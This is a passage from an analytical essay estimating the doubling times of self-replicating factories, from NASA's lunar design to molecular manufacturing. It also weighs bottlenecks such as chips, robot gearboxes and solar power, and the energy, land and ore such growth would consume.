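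The builder of a seed factory could choose the right mix from the start and avoid most of this adjustment. Binder considers a similar case in a simple model where investors use part of the existing economy's output to set up a fully automated sector. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13 percent of national output each year, and in about twelve if they invest only 0.1 percent. The automated sector can grow at the full rate while still small because it buys whatever it cannot make. But 0.1 percent of US national output is roughly 30 billion dollars a year, which would be spent in ordinary markets.

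A seed without such support would have to contain every sector it needed. Real equipment does not scale down like the outputs in the growth equation, which can all be divided by a trillion without changing *g*. If capital followed the same proportions as output in Binder's mix, a one-tonne economy would have a metalworks of about 70 kilograms. UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, describes "mini" steel plants in developing countries that often make 10,000 to 40,000 tonnes a year, with some making 5,000 tonnes or less. At 60 to 120 kilograms of equipment per tonne of yearly output, even a 5,000-tonne plant would need 300 to 600 tonnes of equipment, and probably more because small plants use equipment less efficiently. The seed would also need power stations, chemical works, chip factories and machine-tool plants.

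Binder's one-year figure therefore applies to an industrial system much heavier than one tonne. If a one-tonne seed could keep up the same pace, its 34 doublings to 17 billion tonnes would take about 40 years at emergency use, or 25 years at 168 hours a week. If the smallest complete set of present-day factories weighed 100,000 tonnes, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would need about 17 doublings to reach the same total. That would take 20 years at emergency use, or 13 at 168 hours a week. A seed that heavy would also be hard to assemble, because the machine tools it needs are already in short supply.

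## Designs and forecasts for faster self-replicating factories

A factory designed to copy itself could be much smaller than a complete set of today's industries, because it could use fewer materials, simpler parts and machines that do several jobs. Proposed designs have doubling times from two years down to about 17 minutes, and the fastest depend on technology that nobody has built yet.

### NASA's lunar factory

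The 1980 NASA team chose the mass and doubling time of its lunar factory before working out the details. Freitas and Gilbreath explain that the chosen mass, 100 tonnes, was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. It was also close to the mass below which some equipment would stop shrinking in proportion to its output. For instance, the smallest practical plant for extracting elements with hydrofluoric acid weighs about a tonne.

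The team provisionally assumed a replication time of one year and estimated what equipment could make 100 tonnes of its own components in that time. The equipment would weigh between 63 and 146 tonnes and draw 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, with a nominal figure of 1.7 megawatts. Much of the uncertainty comes from the chemical plant. A one-year replication time is therefore compatible with rough estimates for each subsystem, but this is a weaker result than deriving the time from a finished design.

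The year is also a working year, which takes two calendar years in the team's growth table, probably because a solar-powered factory on the Moon would be in darkness half the time. A factory on Earth with a steady power supply could avoid that delay.

Growth is faster if the factories cooperate. One factory takes a year to build the first copy, two factories working together build the next in half a year, three build another in a third of a year, and so on. The time needed to build *N* copies is

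1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N* years.

This sum grows like the natural logarithm of *N*, so the number of factories multiplies by about 2.7 each working year and doubles about every eight working months. After ten working years there would be about 12,400 factories, compared with 512 if each worked only on its own replica. The study's prediction that annual output would reach a million tonnes after ten working years, or twenty calendar years, assumes that the factories cooperate.

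On flat ground, a factory surrounded by its own copies has no room to build another. Unless the factories can pass materials through the interior to the edge, growth slows from exponential to quadratic, with the total rising only as the square of time.

To make closure easier, the team restricted the factory to 18 chemical elements. The factory could extract enough of each by processing 45 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of product. A factory that used 84 elements in the proportions American industry uses them would need almost 3,000 kilograms per kilogram of product. Either factory could supply more than 90 percent of its materials by mass from 14 kilograms of soil or less, so nearly all the extra digging is for the last few percent. These figures cover materials only. The team thought complete closure was possible in principle but expected that importing 5 to 10 percent of the mass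 might be cheaper.

### Desert machines and lunar printers

Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a similar system for deserts on Earth in 1995. According to Freitas and Merkle, it would consist of a large field of solar cells and a colony of specialised robots called auxons, each 10 to 30 centimetres across, running on electrified ceramic tracks. Some would dig up soil, some would carry it to ovens, and others would make and assemble parts. The number of auxons would double every three to six months, so 34 doublings would take 8.5 to 17 years.

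The ovens would separate the ten most common elements in desert soil at temperatures of up to 2,300°C. Using only common elements reduces the soil and energy needed for each new machine, which partly explains the short doubling time. But Lackner and Wendt did not specify which elements the robots, furnace linings, sensors and chip-making plant would contain, so they did not show that ten would be enough. Hydrogen would probably also leak from the ovens, and it could explode in air.

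Freitas and Merkle list the auxons at about 20 kilograms in a comparison of replicators. That appears to be the mass of a single robot, which could not reproduce without the ovens, tracks and solar cells. The seed would have to include all of these, and its total mass and power are unknown.

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes the lunar plan that could start with as little as 12 tonnes of imported equipment. They modelled it in a spreadsheet, taking some of the inputs from field tests of lunar excavators and chemical plants. The first set of machines weighs about 7.7 tonnes, draws 64 kilowatts and includes eight 3D printers that together make 4 kilograms of parts an hour. If the printers run 70 percent of the time, they make parts equal to the weight of the whole set in about four months.

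The first copies would be heavier than the originals, because parts made from crude lunar alloys must be thicker. Metzger and colleagues assume a factor of 2.5, which raises the four months to more than nine. The early sets also depend on electronics from Earth, but local production would supply 90 percent of them by the third generation and all of them by the sixth. After that, Metzger and colleagues assume that the industry triples every year, doubling every seven to eight months.

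The result is sensitive to printing speed and sunlight. Printers on sale when the paper was written made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, whereas the main case assumes 0.5. At those lower speeds, one generation could take as long as ten years to build the next. Reducing the time with usable sunlight from 70 to 40 percent cuts the industry's growth more than tenfold over the period modelled, because the loss compounds with each generation.

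### Machines the size of molecules

Molecular manufacturing would use molecule-sized machines to assemble products with atomic precision. Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a very large array of tiny machines that makes small components, which later stages join into larger ones. Freitas and Merkle expect replicators based on this technology to copy themselves in about 1,000 seconds, the same figure Drexler used for his replicator in a bottle.

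The main reason for expecting such speed is that small things have less material to assemble and shorter distances to move it. Freitas and Merkle plotted the replication times of 126 species and nine real or proposed machines against their mass. The trend is

*t* = 1.78 × 10⁷ × *M*^(1/4),

where *t* is in seconds and *M* in kilograms. For a bacterium-sized replicator of 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms the formula gives about 53 minutes, and for a one-tonne machine just over three years. It gives ten years for a 100-tonne machine, so NASA's one-year factory would be ten times as fast as the trend. Nearly all the data are biological, and Freitas and Merkle caution that the same law might not apply to machines.

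Starting from a single bacterium-sized replicator, a population that doubled every 1,000 seconds would reach one tonne after about 60 doublings, or 17 hours. The next 34 doublings would take less than ten hours at that rate, although limits on energy and cooling would slow growth long before then. These times also assume a supply of ready-made chemicals, so they leave out the mining and refining that a factory starting from ore would have to do.

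The published designs are slower than this. Nobody has built a molecular assembler, but Freitas and Merkle calculate that the one they designed would replicate at least a thousand times slower than the trend for organisms of its size. They still expect it to replicate at least ten times as fast as conventional industrial machinery.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

In a note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages, without proposing a particular machine. In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Each worker's productivity would roughly double, better-run firms would triple output again, and the number of manual workers would double. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and factories can reproduce without people. The third stage is molecular manufacturing.

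Davidson and Hadshar support their estimate of how long the first robot doublings would take with two calculations. In 2022, American manufacturers added about 2.6 trillion dollars of value using 5.4 trillion dollars of physical capital. If all that value became new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect the gains from round-the-clock work to outweigh the cost of labour, and better management by AI to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They conclude that doubling would take a year or less.

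The second calculation estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back the cost of building it. A robot that did the work of six people each earning 40,000 dollars a year would produce 240,000 dollars of value a year and, at a cost of 100,000 dollars, pay for itself in five months. But that price holds only if the factory already exists and will be used for many years. Including the cost of new factories, and the expense of building them quickly, lengthens the doubling time to one or two years. Cheap AI labour then shortens it to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method.

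They call the note rough, and their estimates are inconsistent. In the main text, the first doublings take on the order of a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years". For a one-tonne seed, the difference could add decades to the time needed to reach the scale of world industry.

They expect later doublings to be much faster, and take days or weeks as the limit. Fruit flies in good conditions can double their numbers in about a day, and rats in about six weeks. Both are capable of complicated behaviour, but they eat food that other organisms have made, so they don't show how quickly something could copy itself from raw materials. Algae are a closer comparison, because they grow from light, water and minerals. The fastest double every couple of hours, but algae cannot generate electricity or build large, stable structures, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*,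 a later part of Binder's series.

### How experience would speed up growth

Industries usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. A learning curve describes this by relating its cost to the total number ever made. If the cost of machines halves, the same factory can build twice as many with the same effort, so the doubling time halves.

Let *d* be the number of times total production must double for the cost to halve. If the first doubling takes a year, doubling number *k* takes

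2^(−(*k* − 1)/*d*) years.

Forethought gives values of *d* between 1 and 10 for the chemical industry, about 3 for the American economy and 0.2 for computer chips, and expects 1 to 5 for robots. The table shows the formula's results for the 34 doublings from one tonne to 17 billion tonnes.

| Production doublings needed to halve the cost (*d*) | Time for all 34 doublings | Length of the last doubling |
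|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 4 thousandths of a second |
| 3 | 4.8 years | 4 hours |
| 5 | 7.7 years | 4 days |
| 10 | 13.5 years | 5 weeks |
| No learning | 34 years | 1 year |

With *d* = 3, the second doubling takes about nine and a half months, the fourth six months and the seventh three. The last entries in the first two rows are physically absurd, so the curve must flatten somewhere. If no doubling could take less than the rats' six weeks, the total for *d* = 3 would be 7.1 years instead of 4.8. The total changes little because the slow early doublings account for most of it.

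This is difficult to apply to a small secret factory, because learning curves count everything an industry has ever produced, and a factory that uses existing technology starts with the world's experience already built into its costs. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that manufacturers have made just under 100,000 humanoid robots. A secret factory that began with ten robots of a similar design would have to double about 13 times to make as many, and total production would then have doubled only once. With *d* = 3, the factory would need about 16 doublings in all to halve the cost.

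A radically new design would have less experience behind it and more room to improve, but it would probably start out slower and less reliable. AI systems might also improve the machines through research and simulation, without waiting for production to grow. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this possibility, but the learning curves they cite do not measure it.

### Robots are only part of the factory

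The number of robots could grow quickly while the supply of power stations, furnaces or chips did not. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that another kind of capital with a less favourable learning curve could slow overall growth. Cheaper robots alone would do little to speed it up, since in Binder's accounts even free robots and computing would shorten the doubling time at wartime intensity by less than a month.

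Power systems that take less energy to build would help more. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* describes a solar power system designed to be built as fast as possible. Ordinary panels last about 25 years and take roughly a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. The proposed panel is a thin plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Workers or robots would roll it out on the ground and replace it after a year. The system, including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, would generate the energy needed to build it in about ten days. The shortest possible doubling time is between ten days and a month after adding the energy for building the factories and the delays in transport and construction.

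The design needs a type of solar cell that manufacturers do not yet make at scale, and a battery catalyst that must last a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. The calculation also covers only energy, which is a more basic limitation. In Binder's model of the present economy, free energy would shorten the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel would then limit growth. He thinks mining and smelting could keep pace with the faster solar power, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips.

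The proposals therefore differ in what supports them as well as in speed.

| Source | Doubling time | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Binder, American economy with full reinvestment | 9 to 14 months | Accounts of working industry |
| Forethought, first robot doublings | About a year, perhaps a few | Working industry, with assumed gains from AI |
| Freitas and Gilbreath | 1 working year | Paper design with the time chosen in advance |
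| Lackner and Wendt | 3 to 6 months | Paper design without full closure |
| Metzger and colleagues, after full closure | 7 to 8 months | Spreadsheet model with faster printing than was then available |
| *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* | 10 days to a month | Paper design for the power system alone |
| Forethought, later doublings | Days or weeks | Learning curves and analogy with animals |
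| Freitas and Merkle, molecular machines | About 1,000 seconds | Theory, with organisms as a benchmark |

No doubling time below about nine months comes from industry as it actually operates, and even the nine months assumes plants that never stop.

### The cost of being small

Large factories need less equipment per unit of output, partly because of geometry. A tank with twice the diameter needs four times as much wall but holds eight times as much. If all of a plant's equipment followed this rule, a plant with a thousandth of the capacity would have a hundredth of the mass, so it would need ten times as much equipment per unit of output. If the full-size plant could double in a year, the small one would take about 26 years to grow to full size, rather than the 6.6 years it would take if it doubled every year.

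Small general-purpose machines tend to be slow. The larger printer in Metzger and colleagues' plan weighs about 300 kilograms. It would need six months to print its own weight if it printed 0.1 kilograms an hour and ran 70 percent of the time. A steelworks can produce its equipment's weight in steel in three to six weeks. Adding printers speeds up a slow factory only to a point, because the factory must also copy the extra printers.

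Metzger and colleagues suggest using the printers to make moulds and then casting most parts in iron or aluminium, which they expect would reach 1 kilogram an hour. They also point out that later generations could build larger and more efficient plants. Those plants would help only once the factory had grown, so the seed's early doublings would still be slow. Its owner could avoid them by starting with a heavier seed.

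Some machines also become faster when they shrink. An arm of half the length that moves at the same speed finishes each movement in half the time. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* proposes shrinking a 6,250-kilogram machine shop to a 50-kilogram "Autofac" that fits in a cubic metre, a fifth of the length in every dimension. If working time also fell to a fifth, the shop's doubling time would drop from one year to about ten weeks. Shrinking helps furnaces less, because small furnaces lose more heat for their size. The Autofac avoids this problem by starting from finished steel.

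### No machine has yet done it

Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw materials. Sipper recounts in *Go Forth* that the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger made small plywood assemblies that showed a simple form of self-replication. Jackrit Suthakorn and Gregory Chirikjian later demonstrated a replicator made of LEGO. Freitas and Merkle note that it copies itself surprisingly fast for its mass, and list its simplicity and use of ready-made parts among the factors affecting replication time. These demonstrations show that machines can assemble copies of themselves, but assembly is only the last step in making a machine from ore.

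One reply is that engineers have had little commercial reason to try. Freitas and Merkle calculate that growing a factory a millionfold would take 2 to 20 years with conventional machinery. Investors would have to pay skilled operators throughout that time and might end up with an obsolete factory. *NPV cost benefit analysis of self replication* argues that the factory could earn money from useful by-products as it grows. A government seeking military power might not need a commercial return.

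The engineer who proposed the Autofac says the obstacle is the lack of an AI that could run it. A commenter with industry experience replies that human machinists still do a lot, such as changing worn cutting tools and clearing tangled metal shavings. Better AI and robot hands could remove these obstacles, but they would not by themselves enable a small set of machines to make all its own parts.

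The NASA team argued that such a set must exist because all the machines in the world contain a finite number of kinds of part, and a finite number of machines make them. The difficulty is the size of the smallest such set. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a test based on the average number of new parts a designer must add to the factory to make each part already in it. The list of parts eventually stops growing if that average is below one, and otherwise grows forever.

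Suppose a design begins with 1,000 parts. If making each part requires adding half a new part to the design on average, the first round adds 500, the next adds 250, and the complete factory has 2,000. With an average of 0.9 the total is 10,000, and with 0.99 it is 100,000. A few products that need long chains of specialised equipment, such as microchips, could therefore make the smallest complete factory many times larger. Freitas and Gilbreath write that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown".

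## Chips and other slow sectors that could hold back the whole

Even a factory that could make all its own parts would make some more slowly than others. If every new machine needs some of each part, the whole factory can grow only as fast as it can make the slowest one.

Suppose a one-tonne factory consists of 990 kilograms of parts that can double every month and 10 kilograms of electronics that can double only once a year. After a year, the fast parts could weigh about 4,000 tonnes on their own, but there would be only 20 kilograms of electronics, enough for two tonnes of working machinery. The whole factory therefore doubles once a year, even though 99 percent of it could double every month. Reaching 17 billion tonnes requires 34 doublings, which would take 34 years instead of 34 months.

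The owner could get around this limit by stockpiling electronics. With ten tonnes in store, the factory could double every month for ten months, reaching about 1,000 tonnes before the stock ran out. Buying electronics from outside as the factory grows has the same effect for as long as the supply lasts. Another kind of control system that could double every month could also help, even if it were ten times as heavy, because using it would add only 9 percent to the factory's mass.

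The owner could also give the slow sector more equipment. A factory that doubles every month needs about 7 kilograms of new electronics a month for each tonne of its mass. If a workshop makes its own weight in electronics in a year, 83 kilograms of workshop per tonne of factory would be enough.

Extra equipment helps less when a sector needs a lot of its own output to expand, as electricity generation does. It also can't shorten fixed waits, such as the time concrete takes to harden. To allow for these waits, the owner must start building earlier and size the new capacity for the larger factory that will exist when they end.

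### From silicon to finished chip

Microchips are the part people most often expect to hold back a self-replicating economy. To make them, manufacturers grow purified silicon into crystals and slice these into thin discs called wafers. A chip factory, or "fab", adds layers of material to each wafer, prints patterns on them with light, etches away the unwanted material and cleans the surface. After thousands of such steps, the wafer is ready for cutting, testing and packaging.

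*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States, describes the delays in chipmaking. A leading-edge fab costs 10 to 25 billion dollars and takes two to four years to build. Most of the money goes on hundreds or thousands of specialised machines, kept in clean rooms that allow no more than 10 or 100 particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic foot of air. A single wafer can take months to pass through the fab.

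Printing the smallest features on a chip requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV printing machines. Each machine costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tons, more than NASA's lunar seed factory. Delivery takes 12 to 18 months, including four or five months for assembly. Assembly and installation in the fab together take seven to nine months.

The engineer's essay gives ASML's output as about 65 machines a quarter in some passages and 65 a year in others. The engineer must mean 65 a year, because he or she treats 200 a year as a breakthrough that would change the essay's conclusion.

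After a fab is built, engineers still have to get it to make working chips. A change at step 50 can cause defects at step 350, and some faults appear only when the fab is processing about a thousand wafers a day. Engineers have to repeatedly run real wafers, find the faults and adjust the process, which has usually taken one to two years for the most advanced chips. AI could speed up the analysis, but the wafers would take just as long to pass through the fab.

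Few companies can make leading-edge chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes more than 90 percent of them, according to *Chips for America* (Yung and Harrison, 2025). In 2026 TSMC's chief executive said cloud-computing companies had told him that its chips were their bottleneck. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes him saying he had also checked the supply of power equipment, server racks and cooling systems, and had found no problem so far.

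### Whether chips would prevent yearly doubling

A commenter on Binder's post about the American economy argues that doubling the output of leading-edge chips every year would be difficult with current technology, if not at first, then perhaps after four doublings. Four doublings would take ASML from 65 EUV machines a year to 1,040, and its suppliers of optics and other specialised parts would have to expand as quickly. The commenter still thinks chips are unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion.

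Binder replies that chips are a small share of the capital such an economy needs, and that building more capacity can make up for long lead times. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, electronics of all kinds make up 6.4 percent of output in the fastest-growing mix of industries, and data centres another 0.5 percent. But he says he hasn't looked at chips in detail, and that his accounts could hide a bottleneck inside a broader sector. He also assumes that AI needs roughly as much computing power as a human brain. He accepts that growth could be much slower if AI needed a thousand times more, though he expects the requirement to fall.

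In his model, growth stays fast despite long delays. If new buildings took an average of two years to become useful and new equipment took six months, his economy would still double every 18 months at wartime intensity, without allowing for costlier mining. A two-year average delay corresponds to a four-year building project, so even if every building took as long as the slowest fabs, growth would still be fast by ordinary standards.

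Building ahead of demand becomes much harder as the doubling time shrinks. If a fab takes three years to build and the economy doubles every year, each new fab must serve an economy eight times as large as when construction began. Fabs under construction would have seven times the capacity of those in operation. That would be expensive, but the economy might be able to afford it if the sector were small. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow 69 billion times larger during construction.

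The table applies the same calculation to the engineer's figures, with three months as an example of a production run.

| Stage | Time | Growth meanwhile at one doubling a year | Growth meanwhile at one doubling a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a leading-edge fab | 2 to 4 years | 4 to 16 times | At least 17 million times |
| Waiting for an EUV machine | 12 to 18 months | 2 to 2.8 times | 4,000 to 260,000 times |
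| Perfecting a new process | 1 to 2 years | 2 to 4 times | 4,000 to 17 million times |
| One production run | 3 months | 1.2 times | 8 times |

Binder's reply is therefore plausible for doubling times of about a year. A factory that doubled every month and made its own chips would need a much faster way to make them.

The engineer's own forecast is far lower. Even with AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed, and with capable humanoid robots, leading-edge chip capacity would grow by 17 to 18 percent a year, compared with 14 percent now. That would double capacity in a little over four years instead of a little over five. The engineer calls this a guess, and it covers only the existing industry over the next two or three years. Binder asks how fast an economy could grow once it had the best mix of industries, so both could be right.

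Skilled labour is another point of disagreement. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude that a shortage of skilled people will limit the growth of chip manufacturing over the next decade, although a large expansion still seems plausible. The engineer thinks training could fix the shortage of technicians fairly quickly. Machines can do the work in Binder's economy, so a shortage of people would not hold it back.

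Some of the delay has commercial causes. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* describes many suppliers of data-centre equipment as old, low-margin manufacturers that have suffered from earlier booms. In the early 2000s, makers of gas turbines expanded to meet a surge in electricity demand, which then collapsed. Suppliers might expand faster if a buyer promised to cover their losses. Stratechery likewise attributes the shortage at TSMC to the company spending too little on new capacity.

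Lead times could also lengthen as the factory grew. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that AI developers once needed to rent only small amounts of computing power, but by the 2020s were buying tens of thousands of processors. Further growth requires new data centres and more chip-making capacity. The Samsung engineer cites Epoch AI's estimate that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, an economy that doubled its computing power every year would add a year to its lead times roughly every three years.

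### Older chips and other substitutes

Another commenter asks Binder whether the problem is chips in general or only the most advanced ones. EUV machines might be hard to multiply, but chips with larger features don't need them. Motor controllers and many sensors can use these simpler chips, so the factory would need the most advanced chips mainly for the AI that runs it.

AI can also run on older chips, but it needs more of them and uses more electricity. Binder's server draws about 12 kilowatts, or 92 watts for each of the roughly 130 workers it replaces. If older chips used ten times as much power for the same work, that would rise to nearly a kilowatt per worker replaced. This is a substantial amount of power but probably not a prohibitive one, although the factory would also need the extra chips. Using older chips would remove the dependence on ASML's EUV machines but not all of the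 delays, because they still need a fab and a long series of production steps.

Substitution can be fast when a government pays for it. In its report on robot production, Epoch AI estimates that American output of synthetic rubber grew more than fourfold a year during the Second World War, having barely grown before the war. Even so, building the industry from almost nothing took four years, and the rest of the American economy supplied the steel, machinery and engineers. A seed factory would have to make or buy these.

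### Gearboxes for robots

High-precision reducers are gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a robot's joint. They are much easier to make than leading-edge chips, but a sudden rise in demand for humanoid robots would soon exhaust the supply.

The humanoid in Epoch AI's estimate has six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, which are gearboxes in its joints. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for about 500,000 humanoids. That is roughly 30 times the 16,000 humanoids built in 2025. The real limit is lower, because other industries also need these gearboxes.

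Making more planetary and cycloidal reducers would soon expose other shortages. Current output of strain wave gears, another kind of reducer, is enough for a million humanoids a year, and current output of torque sensors and precise position sensors is enough for 1.25 million. Tripling the supply of planetary and cycloidal reducers would therefore only double the number of robots made each year. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

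Reducer factories don't need clean rooms, and their tolerances are measured in micrometres instead of nanometres. Epoch AI expects existing plans to quadruple output by 2030. If demand surged at the end of 2027, it thinks output could grow 10- to 30-fold by the end of 2030, doubling every 7 to 11 months. Reducer production could therefore keep up with a factory that doubled every year, but it would hold back one meant to double every month.

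### Solar power in an all-electric economy

A solar-powered economy faces a limit that extra equipment does not remove. Binder calculates that if an economy ran entirely on electricity from today's large solar farms, its power sector would take 1.6 years to generate the electricity needed to reproduce itself, including the electricity its suppliers use. He calls this the sector's payback time. The payback time is about 19 days for steel and 29 days for machine tools.

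If the payback time is *P* years, the economy's growth rate cannot exceed 1/*P* a year. With *P* at 1.6, the limit is about 0.64, so the economy would take at least 13 months to double even if electricity were the only constraint. Including what the other sectors require lowers growth to 0.48 a year and raises the doubling time to 17 months. Building more panels doesn't raise the limit, because each new panel adds to electricity demand as well as supply.

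Batteries lower the limit on growth. With 2023 technology, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a growth rate of 0.61 a year for solar power without storage and 0.37 with four hours of batteries, which lengthens the doubling time from 14 months to 22. Cheaper equipment projected for 2035 would shorten the doubling time with batteries to 17 months. A commenter objects that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agrees.

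The limit applies to today's panels, and new technology could change it. Binder's design for a thin plastic panel is one attempt to raise it, and a commenter on Forethought's note cites duckweed as evidence that solar-powered systems can double much faster. A small factory could also burn gas or buy grid electricity, since its demand would be tiny compared with national supply, but its owner would then rely on someone else's gas wells or power stations.

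### What buying the slowest parts does to secrecy

The easiest way for a small seed factory to grow quickly is to buy the parts that are slowest to make. Chips are especially suitable because a small stock can support a lot of growth. On Binder's figures, 1,000 AI servers would cost 425 million dollars and could replace 130,000 workers. A factory that needed one server at the start could double ten times before it used them all. If AI needed a hundred times as much computing power, which Binder considers plausible, the same stock would last only three or four doublings.

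The factory's purchases must double each time the factory does, until its suppliers can't make any more. Suppose a factory starts with 100 humanoids, buys the reducers for new ones and doubles every month. After about nine months it would have 60,000 humanoids and be adding them at a rate of 500,000 a year, which would use all the planetary and cycloidal reducers the world now makes. From then on it could grow no faster than its supply of reducers, unless it had found a substitute or begun making its own.

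Buying from outside also gives other people a way to slow the factory's growth. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* lists Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands among the countries in the chip supply chain, along with the United States. If they stopped selling, the factory could keep running but expand only as fast as it made the missing parts itself. Suppliers might also notice unusual orders, particularly if the owner offered to pay for new factories to fill them.

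An owner who wanted to avoid depending on continued imports would have to stockpile enough parts before anyone became suspicious. If imported parts made up 1 percent of the factory's mass, growing to 1,000 tonnes would take about 10 tonnes of them, which might be easy to buy quietly. Growing to a million tonnes would take 10,000 tonnes of parts, and growing to 17 billion tonnes would take 170 million. The factory would need nearly all of those 170 million tonnes during the last few doublings.

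## How much power, heat, land and ore a growing factory needs

A growing factory must spend energy on every machine it adds, so its power demand depends on how heavy it is and how fast it doubles. With a doubling time of *T*, a factory of mass *M* adds machinery at a rate of *M* × ln 2 / *T*. Let *E* be its embodied energy, the energy spent in making each kilogram, from mining to assembly. The power it needs per kilogram of its own mass is then

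*p* = *E* × ln 2 / *T*.

If *E* is 50 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram, a factory needs about 1.1 watts per kilogram to double every year, 13 to double every month, 57 to double every week and 400 to double every day. A one-tonne seed that doubled yearly would need 1.1 kilowatts, less than an electric kettle uses. The formula covers only growth, so repairs and idling machines would add to the total.

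### The energy in a kilogram of machinery

The 50 MJ figure is illustrative because good data are scarce. Hertwich, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Critical Review of Climate and Resource Costs and Benefits of Machinery*, call machinery the least researched major part of the world's material use. They estimate that making machinery takes about 400 million tonnes of metal a year and causes greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 2.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 6 kilograms per kilogram of metal. Burning enough coal to produce about 65 MJ of heat would release the same amount. The actual energy use could be higher, because some of the energy comes from gas and nuclear power, which emit less than coal, or lower, because some of the emissions come from chemical reactions in smelting and cement-making.

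Adding up the steps for a simple part gives a similar answer. Open Source Ecology's *Embodied Energy of Machining*, a rough wiki page, gives 6 kilowatt-hours (22 MJ) per kilogram for producing steel and 250 joules per cubic millimetre for cutting it away. The page rounds the second figure up to 12 kilowatt-hours per kilogram removed, but it works out at about 9 kilowatt-hours (32 MJ). A one-kilogram part cut from a 1.5-kilogram block would therefore take about 48 MJ. Precision work takes more. In Catalano's life-cycle study of a high-speed-steel tool for cutting screw threads, manufacturing accounted for most of the primary energy.

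Designs for self-replicating factories imply higher energy use. The later lunar plan, with 7.7 tonnes of machines drawing 64 kilowatts, would use roughly 60 to 80 MJ per kilogram of parts printed. NASA's 100-tonne lunar factory would use about 540 MJ per kilogram to copy itself in a year at its nominal power of 1.7 megawatts, and about 150 MJ at the lowest estimate of its power. The difference presumably comes from having to extract 18 elements from ordinary soil. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) adopts Drexler's estimate of 100 MJ per kilogram for molecule-sized machines. A factory that starts from ore will therefore probably need more than 50 MJ per kilogram.

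### From one tonne to 17 billion

The table applies the formula to a one-tonne seed with an embodied energy of 50 MJ per kilogram.

| Doublings | Mass (tonnes) | Power, doubling yearly | Power, doubling weekly | Solar panels, yearly | Solar panels, weekly | Rock moved so far (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.1 MW | 59 MW | 0.03 km² | 1.5 km² | 20,000 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 1.2 GW | 60 GW | 29 km² | 1,500 km² | 20 million |
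| 25 | 34 million | 37 GW | 1.9 TW | 920 km² | 48,000 km² | 640 million |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 1.2 TW | 62 TW | 29,000 km² | 1.5 million km² | 20 billion |
| 34 | 17 billion | 19 TW | 980 TW | 470,000 km² | 25 million km² | 330 billion |

After ten yearly doublings, the factory uses about as much power as a large office building. After 20 it needs the output of a large power station, and after 34 it uses about as much energy as the world does now. A factory that doubles weekly passes the world's current power use of 20 terawatts between the 28th and 29th doublings and ends up using about 50 times that much.

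The solar columns assume that each square metre of panel yields an average of 40 watts over day and night. This follows from the most generous case in Freitas's paper, with 400 watts of usable sunlight for eight hours a day and 30 percent conversion. His least favourable figures, 100 watts and 10 percent, would make the areas 12 times as large, and the gaps between panels in a real solar farm would take up more land.

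On the generous assumption, a factory that doubled every week would cover about a sixth of the world's land by the end. Its panels would also have to generate as much energy as was used to make them in less than ten days. Ordinary panels take about a year, and Binder's plastic film takes about ten days before allowing for its factories and for delays. The second-to-last column therefore shows only how much sunlight such a factory would need, and nobody has a design that could collect it at that pace.

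### Why the mine is bigger than the factory

The rock column assumes machines that are 98 percent iron and 2 percent copper by mass, but the copper accounts for more than half of the rock.

At today's typical ore grade of about 0.5 percent, a tonne of copper requires 200 tonnes of ore even if nothing is lost in processing. Nassar, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Rock-to-Metal Ratio*, assume that smelters and refineries recover 90 percent, which raises the ore needed to 222 tonnes. An open pit also removes barren rock to reach the ore. For surface mines without better data, Nassar and colleagues assume two tonnes of this waste for each tonne of ore, which would bring the total to 667 tonnes.

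The world average for copper is lower, at about 510 tonnes of rock per tonne of metal, because some mines are underground and many also produce other metals, which account for part of the rock. Individual copper operations range from about 2 to 17,000 tonnes. Iron needs only about 9 tonnes, according to the University of Arizona's *New Metric for Understanding Mine Wastes* (2022). A tonne of the illustrative machinery therefore takes 8.8 tonnes of rock for its iron and 10.3 for its copper.

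After 20 doublings, the factory would have moved about 20 million tonnes of rock, leaving a hole 50 metres deep and nearly 400 metres on each side. The factory's own metal, by contrast, would melt down into a cube about 50 metres across. After 34 doublings, the total rock moved would be close to the 320 billion tonnes of earth and rock that Galbraith and colleagues say machines now shift in a year. The factory would have to move half of its total during the last doubling, however short that was.

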